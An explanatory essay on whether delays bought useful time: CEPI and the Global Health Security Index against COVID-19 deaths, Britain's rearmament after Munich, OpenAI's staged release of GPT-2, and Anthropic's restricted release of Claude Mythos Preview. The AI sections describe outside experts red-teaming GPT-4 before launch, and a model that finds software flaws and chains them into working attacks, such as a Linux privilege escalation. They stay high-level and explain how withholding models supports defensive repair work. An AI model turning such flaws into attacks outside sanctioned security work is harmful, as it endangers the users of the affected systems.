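Governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in January 2017 with about $460 million. They had seen Ebola vaccines sit unfinished for years until the West African epidemic. CEPI made MERS one of its first targets and in 2018 began funding Oxford's MERS vaccine, which used the same carrier virus as Oxford's later COVID-19 vaccine. On 23 January 2020, a week before WHO declared an international emergency, CEPI announced money for three COVID-19 vaccines.

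Of those three, only Moderna's reached the public, and CEPI contributed only about $1 million to it. The American government soon committed at least $5 billion to COVID-19 research, including vaccines and tests, according to *One-year in*. CEPI's main contribution was that it already had staff, contracts and a MERS programme when the outbreak began. That probably saved weeks for some projects, but it's hard to say how many.

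### Did the preparedness index predict deaths?

Before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions on topics such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospitals. It ranked the United States and Britain highest, South Korea ninth and New Zealand 35th. Taiwan had no score because the index covers countries that take part in WHO's health regulations, and Taiwan is excluded from WHO.

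The index did poorly in early tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The study treated this as no useful relation, and countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, not fewer. Most of the published tests had similar results, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

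Reported deaths are misleading for comparing countries, because countries with high scores tend to count their dead more completely and have older populations.

| | High score, older population | Low score, younger population |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Actual deaths | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Deaths expected for a population of that age | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.5 | 2 |

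By reported deaths the first country did almost seven times worse than the second, but after both corrections it did four times better.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, calculated the ratio in the last row for 183 countries, using American death rates at each age to estimate expected deaths. The correlation between the scores and these ratios was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths, and the scores accounted for about 15% of the differences between countries. The relation survived an adjustment for national income, but it disappeared when the researchers used estimates of deaths from WHO or *The Economist* instead. Some of the researchers worked for an organisation that had helped to create the index.

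Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores on the index with deaths in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but with fewer by July 2021 (−0.55). One plausible reason for the change is that the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first.

The index may also measure wealth and competent government more than preparation for disease. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) finds that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but that this relation mostly disappeared among rich countries. The index is therefore weak evidence that preparation saved lives. South Korea's early testing is better evidence because the link between the reform and the result is much easier to trace.

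### Geography, memory, trust and luck

Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 194 elsewhere. Taiwan and South Korea had also both had an earlier coronavirus outbreak, so people may have been careful because they remembered it, whatever their governments had prepared. A comparison with four other countries helps to separate these explanations. The death rates are rounded.

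| | Large SARS or MERS outbreak | Island or closed land border | Confirmed deaths per million by the end of November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | 5 |
| Canada | Yes | No | 300 |
| United States | No | No | 800 |
| Britain | No | Yes | 900 |

Being an island makes it easier to keep a virus out, but only if the government acts in time. Britain did badly because its government left the borders open in early 2020. Geography explains less of South Korea's success than of Taiwan's, because South Korea never banned travellers from most of China.

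New Zealand did about as well as South Korea by closing its borders and locking down, despite a middling preparedness score and no real experience of SARS. This is the best evidence against the importance of preparation. But the lockdown kept most people at home for weeks, while Taiwan needed no lockdown in 2020. For an island, therefore, good preparation may mainly have reduced the disruption needed to get the same result.

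Painful experience of one outbreak does not guarantee a good result in the next. Canada had about 250 SARS cases and more than 40 deaths, yet it did not have a good result against COVID-19, although it did much better than the United States. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security Index*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues found that countries with earlier SARS or MERS cases had lower excess mortality for about the first 300 days, but that the advantage had faded by day 500. Their measure of experience was crude because a single imported case was enough to count, which put the United States in the same group as Taiwan.

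Memory and preparation are hard to separate because the same outbreaks produced both. A frightened public will wear masks without being told to, but producing 35,000 test results takes preparation. Taiwan's system still worked when COVID-19 arrived 17 years after SARS, though memory might be expected to fade in that time. Lin, Wu and Wu think Taiwan's exclusion from WHO and its distrust of Chinese information kept officials alert, and few other governments have those reasons to stay alert.

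Trust probably mattered as well. Rose and colleagues found fewer excess deaths in countries with more social cohesion and less perceived corruption. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, the part of the index covering the quality of government and social conditions predicted deaths better than the parts on laboratories or hospitals. But people may also trust a government because it handles emergencies well, which could explain some of the link.

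Luck played a part over a few weeks. In South Korea in 2015, most patients infected nobody, but one infected 85 people. If Taiwan's first patient had felt well at the airport, she might have started an outbreak like the one in Daegu. Luck is less likely to explain why Taiwan's total stayed at seven deaths from June to November, when infected travellers were still arriving.

Taiwan and South Korea led early on but did worse later. Taiwan's total had reached 853 deaths by 25 March 2022, according to *The Collateral Effect of COVID-19*, and more than 10,000 people there died of COVID-19 in 2022 as a whole. South Korea had more than 20,000 deaths that year. By then both governments had stopped trying to contain the virus, because the Omicron variant was much more infectious. Most people had been vaccinated before they caught it, so the delay still saved many lives.

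Taiwan made poor use of some of the time it had gained. When its first large outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1% of its people had received a vaccine dose. Taiwan had trouble buying vaccines, partly because of its dispute with China, but few people wanted the doses it did have while the island seemed safe. A year later, when Omicron spread, many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated.

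## Did Britain gain more than Germany from the year after the Munich Agreement?

Britain probably did not gain more than Germany. Between September 1938 and September 1939 Britain greatly improved its defences against bombers, and in that area it may well have gained more. But over the same year the German army overtook the French one. Germany also took the weapons, factories and gold of Czechoslovakia, which would have been on Britain's side in a war in 1938. Historians still disagree, partly because the answer depends on how that war would have gone.

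At Munich, on the night of 29–30 September 1938, the leaders of Britain, France, Italy and Germany agreed to give Germany the Sudetenland, the border region that held most of Czechoslovakia's German speakers and most of its border fortifications. Czechoslovakia had no part in the negotiations but accepted the terms. In March 1939 Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands anyway, and in September he invaded Poland, which led Britain and France to declare war on Germany.

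Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, said the agreement had secured peace, and when war came his defenders argued that he had at least gained time. John Slessor, a senior planner at the Air Ministry in 1938, later wrote that the "breathing space" had helped Britain's defences catch up with Germany's power to attack. Grimwood (1996), in *Aftermath of Munich*, tests that claim against the records of British rearmament.

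### Was Chamberlain trying to buy time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to have to fight eventually. They argue that these leaders made concessions to postpone the war until rearmament had turned the balance in Britain's favour, which the leaders thought would happen by the end of the decade.

Britain's military leaders wanted more time before fighting Germany. Defence planners had concluded in 1935 that Britain would not be ready for such a war until 1939, even if it began rearming at once, according to the National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville*. The chiefs of staff, who headed the three armed services, also feared having to fight Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time. According to HistoryNet, they firmly supported appeasement for as long as Britain lacked the forces to back up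 its diplomacy. During the Munich crisis they advised that it would be better to fight six to twelve months later.

Chamberlain fits the theory less well. Grimwood concludes that he wanted to prevent the war altogether. On 19 March 1939, four days after German troops entered Prague, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he never accepted that war was inevitable. The historian Tim Bouverie told History Hit (2019) that when ministers urged Chamberlain to speed up rearmament after Munich, he objected that he had brought back peace. *When states appease* (2014) suggests a third motive, that Chamberlain's party and the voters wanted the money spent at home and appeasement seemed to make that safe.

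"Buying time" therefore describes the aims of the chiefs of staff better than those of the prime minister. Chamberlain's motive doesn't change what each side gained from the year, since a government can make good use of a delay it didn't plan. But a prime minister who thinks he has prevented a war has less reason to hurry, and in the first few months he did not hurry much. In November 1938 the Cabinet approved 3,700 extra fighter aircraft but placed orders for only half of them. It also turned down a plan to concentrate on heavy bombers, because of the cost.

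### What each side had

The table covers the forces that matter most to the argument. The last column shows their state when Germany attacked France in May 1940 and Britain that summer.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 | May to August 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British squadrons with Spitfires or Hurricanes | 6 | 26 | |
| British fighters built in the month | 40 | 93 | 496 (July) |
| Radar stations in Britain | 5 | 20 | |
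| British heavy anti-aircraft guns | 334 (October) | About 700 | |
| British divisions for a war in Europe | 2 | 5 | About 10 |
| British conscription | None | Since spring 1939 | In force |
| German first-line aircraft | 2,847 | 3,609 | |
| German armoured divisions | 3, with light tanks | 6 | 10, some with medium tanks |
| German fortifications facing France | Hurried construction | Much further along | |
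| German raw materials | Oil nearly exhausted | Czech stocks, Soviet trade agreed | Soviet supplies arriving |
| French divisions minus German divisions | +15 | −24 | −45 |

Britain's gains in the air came mainly from decisions it had made before Munich. Factories delivered about 1,020 fighters between October 1938 and August 1939, and monthly output rose from 40 in September to 117 in March. The military historian Williamson Murray (2014) argues in the Churchill journal *Finest Hour* that the government deserves little credit for this, because the Cabinet's only change was to extend the fighter contracts from two years to three, which did nothing to speed up deliveries. Even so, the RAF would not have had those fighters if war had begun in October 1938, so they count as productive use of the year.

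The army gained much less from the first six months. Chamberlain resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939, when it seemed that France might not help Britain if Germany invaded Holland. He announced conscription in April. The Ministry of Supply, which was meant to organise the production of army equipment, began full operations on 1 August, a month before the war.

### Britain's air defences in 1938

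The best argument for waiting is that Britain had very few defences against bombers in September 1938. Many people expected a "knock-out blow", a massive air attack on London at the start of a war. Chamberlain told his Cabinet on 24 September that he had flown home over London, imagined a German bomber on the same course, and wondered what protection he could offer the thousands of homes below.

An Air Ministry report on the crisis, which Crossland, in *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, quotes, admitted that the RAF's readiness for war was "not at a high level". A list of shortages from October 1938, reprinted by Grimwood, gives the details. It covers 19 kinds of equipment, from searchlights to spare fighters, and on average Britain lacked 72% of what it needed. Averaging such different things is crude, but some of the individual entries are bad enough:

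- Of the 29 fighter squadrons, 24 had obsolescent aircraft.
- There were no reserve fighters to replace losses.
- Britain had about a third of the heavy anti-aircraft guns it needed, and none of the light ones on the list.

The few modern squadrons had problems too. The Hurricanes' guns could not fire above 15,000 feet, and the only Spitfire squadron was untrained and did not yet have all its aircraft.

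Radar made the biggest difference. Before radar, fighters had little hope of catching a bomber unless they were already in the air when it arrived, and keeping enough of them in the air all day would have taken an enormous force. In 1938 only the stations around the Thames estuary were working. By September 1939 the 20 stations could detect aircraft at medium height a hundred miles out to sea, so pilots could wait on the ground until someone told them where to go. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the RAF's wartime history, compares the effect to multiplying the number of fighters many times.

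Rearming earlier might not have solved the problem. France rushed to order aircraft between 1933 and 1935, and by 1938 it had hundreds that were unfit to fight the Germans. According to Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, the historian John Charmley thinks Britain would have had more obsolete aircraft in 1940 if it had expanded its air force as fast as Winston Churchill wanted. Peden points out that the RAF won the Battle of Britain with aircraft that Chamberlain's government had ordered.

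### What Germany gained

Germany gained weapons as well as time when it seized well-armed Czechoslovakia in March 1939, almost without a fight. Hitler claimed to have captured 1,582 aircraft and more than a million rifles there, while a Czechoslovak source gives lower figures of 1,231 aircraft and 630,000 rifles. Grimwood says Germany captured enough equipment for 15 infantry divisions. Murray says the equipment went to four army divisions and to the divisions of the Waffen-SS, and that Germany sold much of the rest to Balkan countries for foreign currency. The two accounts could both be right, because Murray's figure covers only what Germany kept.

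The Czech tanks mattered most, as three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France in May 1940 had them. Germany also acquired the Skoda arms works, 18,500 tons of copper and smaller amounts of other metals. In the summer of 1939 the Czechoslovak national bank, under German pressure, moved about 810,000 ounces of gold from London to Berlin despite a British embargo. Britain also lost a supplier, as the Cabinet had approved an order for 2,200 tons of Czech armour plate in November 1938.

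The balance on land also shifted without Czech help. P. E. Caquet, in *1938 vs. 1940* (2018), points out that Germany had reintroduced conscription only in 1935, so by 1938 it had been forming new divisions for just three years. France was already armed at or close to its full potential and could add little. France therefore went from having 15 more divisions than Germany to 24 fewer in a year. Germany's tanks in 1938 were also light models, the first of which had only machine guns.

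Germany badly needed the relief. Murray describes an economy close to breaking down in the autumn of 1938. Arms firms were using up emergency stocks because Germany had no foreign currency to buy more, and Romania was about to cut off its oil. The Reich Defence Committee reported in October 1938 that a catastrophe would have been inevitable if the tension had continued past the 10th. But officials who want a bigger share of scarce materials have reason to exaggerate. Murray doubts that the economy would have collapsed in a war, though he thinks it could not have supported a major one.

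Germany's shortages continued after Munich. Two weeks after the conference, Hermann Göring announced that the air force would grow fivefold, which was never realistic. In January 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' steel by 30% and their aluminium by 47%. The economic historian Richard Overy, whom Grimwood quotes, blames the military for many of the difficulties. Officers insisted on the highest quality, interfered at every stage of production and preferred small specialist firms to the car industry's assembly lines. In August 1939, weeks before it invaded Poland, Germany still had no plan for switching its aircraft industry to war production.

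Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction*, his history of the Nazi economy, that these limits were one of Hitler's reasons for fighting in 1939. Germany could not keep up its pace of rearmament, while Britain and France were speeding up, so Hitler had little to gain by waiting. If that's right, a delay of three or four years might have favoured Britain even though the first year did not, because Germany could plunder Czechoslovakia only once and British production was growing faster.

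### How would a war in 1938 have gone?

Churchill argued in 1948 that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could easily have stopped Hitler in 1938, and that the year's delay had left Britain and France in a "much worse position". From the 1960s, revisionist historians replied that Chamberlain had faced three enemies with too little money, and that his mixture of diplomacy and rearmament was reasonable. Others then defended something closer to Churchill's view, including Murray and Alastair Parker, who accepted that Chamberlain's choices were limited but thought he had chosen conciliation every time. Peden observes that historians have argued for six decades without agreeing, often because they make different assumptions about what would have happened under another policy. The three assumptions below matter most for the balance between Britain and Germany.

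Germany probably could not have bombed Britain from German bases in 1938 well enough to matter much. German fighters of the time lacked the range to escort bombers from Germany to Britain. Barely half the aircraft in German combat squadrons were ready to fly in 1938, and a staff officer in the air fleet that would have attacked Britain thought it could inflict only pinpricks. In 1940 Germany attacked from bases in Belgium and northern France, and still lost. British ministers knew that bases mattered, so in January 1939 they decided to treat an invasion of Holland as a reason for war.

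Germany would have had to defeat Czechoslovakia and then France before it could attack Britain in strength, which would have taken until the summer of 1939 at the earliest. This considerably weakens the case for waiting, because defenders of Munich usually point to the six modern fighter squadrons the RAF had in September 1938. By the summer of 1939, even at the peacetime rate of production, the RAF would have had most of the 26 modern squadrons in the table, less any it lost in France. A war in 1938 might also have increased production sooner, since the largest increase in fighter output came after war began in 1939. Britain produced about 1,950 fighters from September 1939 to June 1940, nearly twice as many as in the eleven months before.

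**How long would the Czechs have held out?** The British chiefs of staff thought nothing could save the Czech army from decisive defeat, and many in France feared that it might collapse within weeks, according to E-International Relations' *Appeasement and the Munich Crisis*. Grimwood calls the British view unfounded. Czechoslovakia had about 35 divisions, mountains along much of its border and a long line of forts. When it mobilised on 23 September, it armed more than a million troops within five days, according to The Smart Set's *Before It's Too Late*. Murray thinks its long-term position was hopeless but that it would have been much harder to invade than Poland. Germany had barely enough divisions for an invasion, so even if it had won, it might have lost many of the tanks it later used in France.

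By September 1939 Britain and France had a new ally in Poland, which they had promised to defend. Poland had been undecided in 1938, and after Munich it took a piece of Czechoslovakia. But its army was poorly equipped and had not finished mobilising when Germany attacked, and in mid-September the Soviet Union invaded from the east.

**Would France have attacked?** France's best opportunity was in 1938, when the German fortifications were unfinished and Germany could spare only a handful of divisions to hold them. Yet Murray, who thinks the Allies should have fought, expects that the French would have attempted very little. French generals did not trust the count of divisions that Caquet relies on as a measure of strength, because Germany had more armoured divisions, larger reserves of men and a faster mobilisation. They also believed that Germany had 6,000 serviceable aircraft to their 1,500,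 although the German first line was less than half that size. In September 1939, with most of the German army in Poland, the French advanced a few miles and then withdrew. They would probably have done much the same a year earlier, in which case their lead of 15 divisions would have done little to help the Czechs.

However, the case against waiting does not depend on a French attack. Even if the French had stayed in their fortifications in 1938, Germany would have had to fight a long war with almost no oil under a British naval blockade, and then invade France with three or four armoured divisions instead of ten.

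Soviet help for the Czechs is too uncertain to count for much. The Soviet Union had promised to act only if France did, and it shared no border with Czechoslovakia. Parker still thought in 2000 that there was too little evidence of Stalin's intentions. Germany's gain from the Soviet Union is clearer, because Soviet deliveries of raw materials weakened the blockade after the two countries signed their pact in August 1939. Germany had little prospect of such deliveries in 1938.

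Britain also gained more united support for war, a real advantage that none of these counts include and that nobody can convert into a number of divisions. In September 1938 all the self-governing Dominions except New Zealand strongly opposed a war over Czechoslovakia, and Chamberlain thought he could not ask Britons to die to keep German speakers from leaving it. The German occupation of Prague in March 1939 changed many minds. Chamberlain had feared that conscription would cause strikes, but none followed when he introduced it that spring.

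### Subtracting Germany's gains from Britain's

Relative gain is Britain's or its ally's gain minus Germany's. It equals the change in the lead over Germany, so it can be calculated even where only the size of the lead is known. The aircraft figures below are for whole calendar years, and the figures for divisions are Caquet's.

| | Lead over Germany in 1938 | Lead over Germany in 1939 | Relative gain |
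|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft built in the year, Britain | 2,827 − 5,235 = −2,408 | 7,940 − 8,295 = −355 | +2,053 |
| Army divisions, France | +15 | −24 | −39 |

In aircraft production, Britain gained more than Germany from the delay. Its yearly output rose by 5,113 aircraft and Germany's by 3,060, and by 1940 Britain was well ahead in output. These figures somewhat overstate Britain's gain, because more than half of the aircraft it built in 1939 were trainers and other minor types. When war broke out, Germany's first-line air strength was still more than twice that of the RAF at home. But radar added to Britain's gain, because it helped Britain defend itself far more than it could have helped Germany attack.

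On land, the relative loss was 39 divisions, or 36 after counting Britain's three extra divisions. Neither figure includes the 35 Czech divisions that disappeared or the Polish divisions that replaced them.

The figures of 2,053 aircraft and −36 divisions can't be added together, but the land balance mattered first because Germany could not attack Britain in strength until it had won on land. If France had held, Britain would have had much less need of its new fighters. This is the main reason to think that the year was a loss overall. It is not conclusive, because France still had about 3,000 tanks to Germany's 2,400 in May 1940 and lost largely because of how it used them, so with better French generals the delay might have looked like a success.

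Britain used the year productively in the air, since its radar stations and fighters were in place in 1940 and worked. But it was probably still worse off against Germany in September 1939 than a year earlier, because Germany had gained more from the same year. Chamberlain's Cabinet never discussed whether a delay would help Britain more than Germany. Oliver Stanley, the trade minister, did ask how the two sides would compare if Britain gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later, but he asked too late for the chiefs of staff to finish their answer.

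## What happened while GPT-2 and other early AI models were held back?

Researchers used the delays mostly to study the models. In 2019 the company OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for almost nine months. Meanwhile, it and its partners produced several studies of misuse and a detector that was too weak to use alone. There is no sign that any social network or email provider adopted a new defence because of the delay. After about six months, two recent graduates published their own copy of the model. Developers of most of the later models spent the delays on the models' own safeguards.

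GPT-2 is an early and unusually well-documented case of holding back an AI model to gain time. The model, now outdated, could write a few coherent paragraphs before it began to ramble, and by 2024 anyone could train a comparable one for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could plausibly continue a news story from its opening, though it sometimes changed the subject or described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) that it would not publish the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse, and automate spam and phishing.

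OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it expected that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes broader hopes that the delay would allow time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt.

In February OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, which meant publishing the model in four sizes, one at a time. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The last column shows how credible people found each version's text in a Cornell University survey, which did not cover the smallest version.

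| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The last step doubled the size of the model but raised its credibility score by only 0.19. OpenAI cited this small increase as a reason to release the larger model. At least by this measure, the company was holding back very little during the last eleven weeks.

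### What the research produced

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger models. It also published its legal agreement for sharing models so that other developers could use it. One of the groups, at Cornell, found that 72% of readers in one sample judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 articles for the test, as a propagandist presumably would, so the 72% figure overstates what the model could do unaided.

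A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and it then produced propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked on output from versions of GPT-2 retrained on specialised text. For researchers without access to the model, OpenAI published about 250,000 GPT-2 outputs for each combination of model and settings. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the whole effort.

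The detector came closest to being a defence. It recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but at that accuracy most of the posts it flagged on a large website could be false alarms. Suppose a social network screens a million posts a day, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false alarms. With 99.9% accuracy, there would be only 990 false alarms.

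OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It therefore advised using the detector only alongside human judgement and other evidence, such as information about the account that posted the text. It published the detector anyway, while admitting that this would help people evade it.

OpenAI also expected detection to become harder as models grew, and it did. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, it released another detector, which caught only 26% of AI-written text in OpenAI's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July. Even if the 2019 detector was useful against GPT-2, it offered little protection once millions of people began writing with AI.

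In its announcements and final report, OpenAI named no platform that had adopted a defence during the nine months. Some may have done so, because companies rarely describe their spam filters, but OpenAI had good reason to mention such a success. The changes it did mention were among AI developers. For example, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Hugging Face adopted staged releases of their own.

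### How much delay did OpenAI buy?

In late August 2019, within nine days of OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a full-size copy of GPT-2. Both had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, and neither had worked on language models before. Google provided the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. OpenAI had kept its training data secret, so they collected their own the way OpenAI had, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. On most of the tests they ran, their model predicted text about as well as the original.

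If OpenAI had not withheld the full model, anyone could have downloaded it in February. The decision therefore delayed access by about six months for people who could use a model but not train one. OpenAI then withheld its own version for roughly ten more weeks, which can have added very little to the delay.

Holding back GPT-2 delayed skilled groups by less than six months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 without publishing the result, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. A government that wanted to produce propaganda could presumably also have found the $50,000 to replicate the model, and would not have told OpenAI. The delay probably held up ordinary spammers most.

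Cohen thought the secrecy slowed work on defences more than it slowed copying. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI's detector, which was built on Facebook's language model RoBERTa, gives him some support. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Facebook developed RoBERTa with the help of the dataset that Gokaslan and Cohen made to get around OpenAI's secrecy. But the secrecy did not stop work on defences, because OpenAI's published samples let outsiders test detectors without the full model.

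### Was there a danger, and did that matter?

Many researchers doubted from the start that GPT-2 was dangerous. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics in the field as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special, or that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity. *OpenAI*, an open letter in the AI magazine The Gradient, asked the company to publish the model and compared the risk to that of Photoshop, which people had learned to live with. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

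The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself, since publishing the full model in February seems unlikely to have caused much harm. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although the 774-million-parameter model and the Brown copy had both been public since August. Ten weeks is a short test, OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat, and successful machine-written spam is hard to notice. Still, nobody demonstrated serious harm from GPT-2.

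OpenAI's defenders had a different aim, which depended less on how dangerous GPT-2 was. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. This explains why OpenAI completed its schedule in November even though others had already released larger models. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called the release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, but might set a precedent.

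As a rehearsal, GPT-2's staged release had mixed results. A few developers copied the procedure in 2019, but OpenAI took a different approach with its next model, GPT-3, which it began offering as an online service in 2020 without ever publishing the parameters. With an online service, a developer can block a user or add a filter later. OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2 if something went wrong, because it ended up as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the term has become vaguer since GPT-2.

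One weakness of GPT-2's staged release was that OpenAI chose the outsiders who examined the model. Researchers who depend on a company for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets access during a staged release.

People who took part still disagree about the lessons of the episode. In 2025 OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, responded that releasing the model step by step had been sensible, that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it, and that the company now seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

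Clark is more critical of what he and his colleagues did. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that they used GPT-2 to make "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. He compares the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Clark and Brundage both helped write the 2019 announcements, so Clark's criticism of their work carries more weight than Brundage's defence of it. *GPT2 five years on* quotes Clark's lesson, which is to support a few policies that would be good in any future instead of betting on one prediction.

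### Safeguards and outside defences in later models

A developer can use a delay to improve the model's own safeguards or to help other people build defences outside the model. If OpenAI trains its chatbot not to write phishing emails, a criminal can switch to another company's model, but a better email filter would stop some of the messages whichever model wrote them. Repairing software flaws, which became the main issue when Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, also helps whichever model an attacker uses.

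OpenAI did almost no work on safeguards for GPT-2. It published a description of the model's biases but did not remove them, and the Middlebury experiment showed how easily a user could retrain the model for propaganda. OpenAI intended the delay to give others time to prepare defences, but it mostly produced knowledge about the problem.

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 to a small group of selected users in April 2022, began inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, and opened it to everyone on 28 September. It used those months mainly to strengthen the filters that block violent and sexual images. Stability AI had planned to let people use its own generator, Stable Diffusion, online before publishing the model's parameters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the parameters 12 days after the online version appeared, and estimates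 that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. By the time DALL-E 2 opened to everyone, people could already run Stable Diffusion on their own computers without any filter.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had tried to make it misbehave. In the company's own tests, the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. Nearly all of the improvement made during the delay was in the model's safeguards. OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, so schools and banks could not have used that time to prepare for it.

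OpenAI asked for outside defences more directly with Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In March 2024 the company publicly described the model, which it had developed in late 2022, but gave access only to a small group of partners. It also urged banks to stop using customers' voices to identify them. By then other companies were already selling voice cloning. That January, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the Federal Communications Commission responded to cloned voices already in use by ruling that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices.

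## Were software flaws repaired while Claude Mythos Preview was restricted?

Developers repaired some flaws, but far fewer than the model found. Large companies repaired many in their own products, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which is maintained by small, often unpaid teams. By 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers and knew of 629 patches.

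### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives several examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

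The programmer Simon Willison quotes one of Anthropic's tests in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test.

Anthropic expected other developers to catch up soon. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June it announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many Glasswing members could repair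 flaws themselves, whereas OpenAI's partners had mostly been able only to study the danger from GPT-2.

Willison was not a member, but he thought the extra time was worth the restriction. He also searched OpenBSD's public records for the 27-year-old flaw and found a patch dated 25 March, so at least that repair came before the announcement.

### From a suspected flaw to a safe computer

A repair normally takes five steps:

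1. Candidate: the model records a crash or a suspected flaw.
2. Confirmation: a security researcher reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. Report: Anthropic tells the maintainers privately.
4. Patch: the maintainers correct the code and publish the new version.
5. Installation: users update their own copies.

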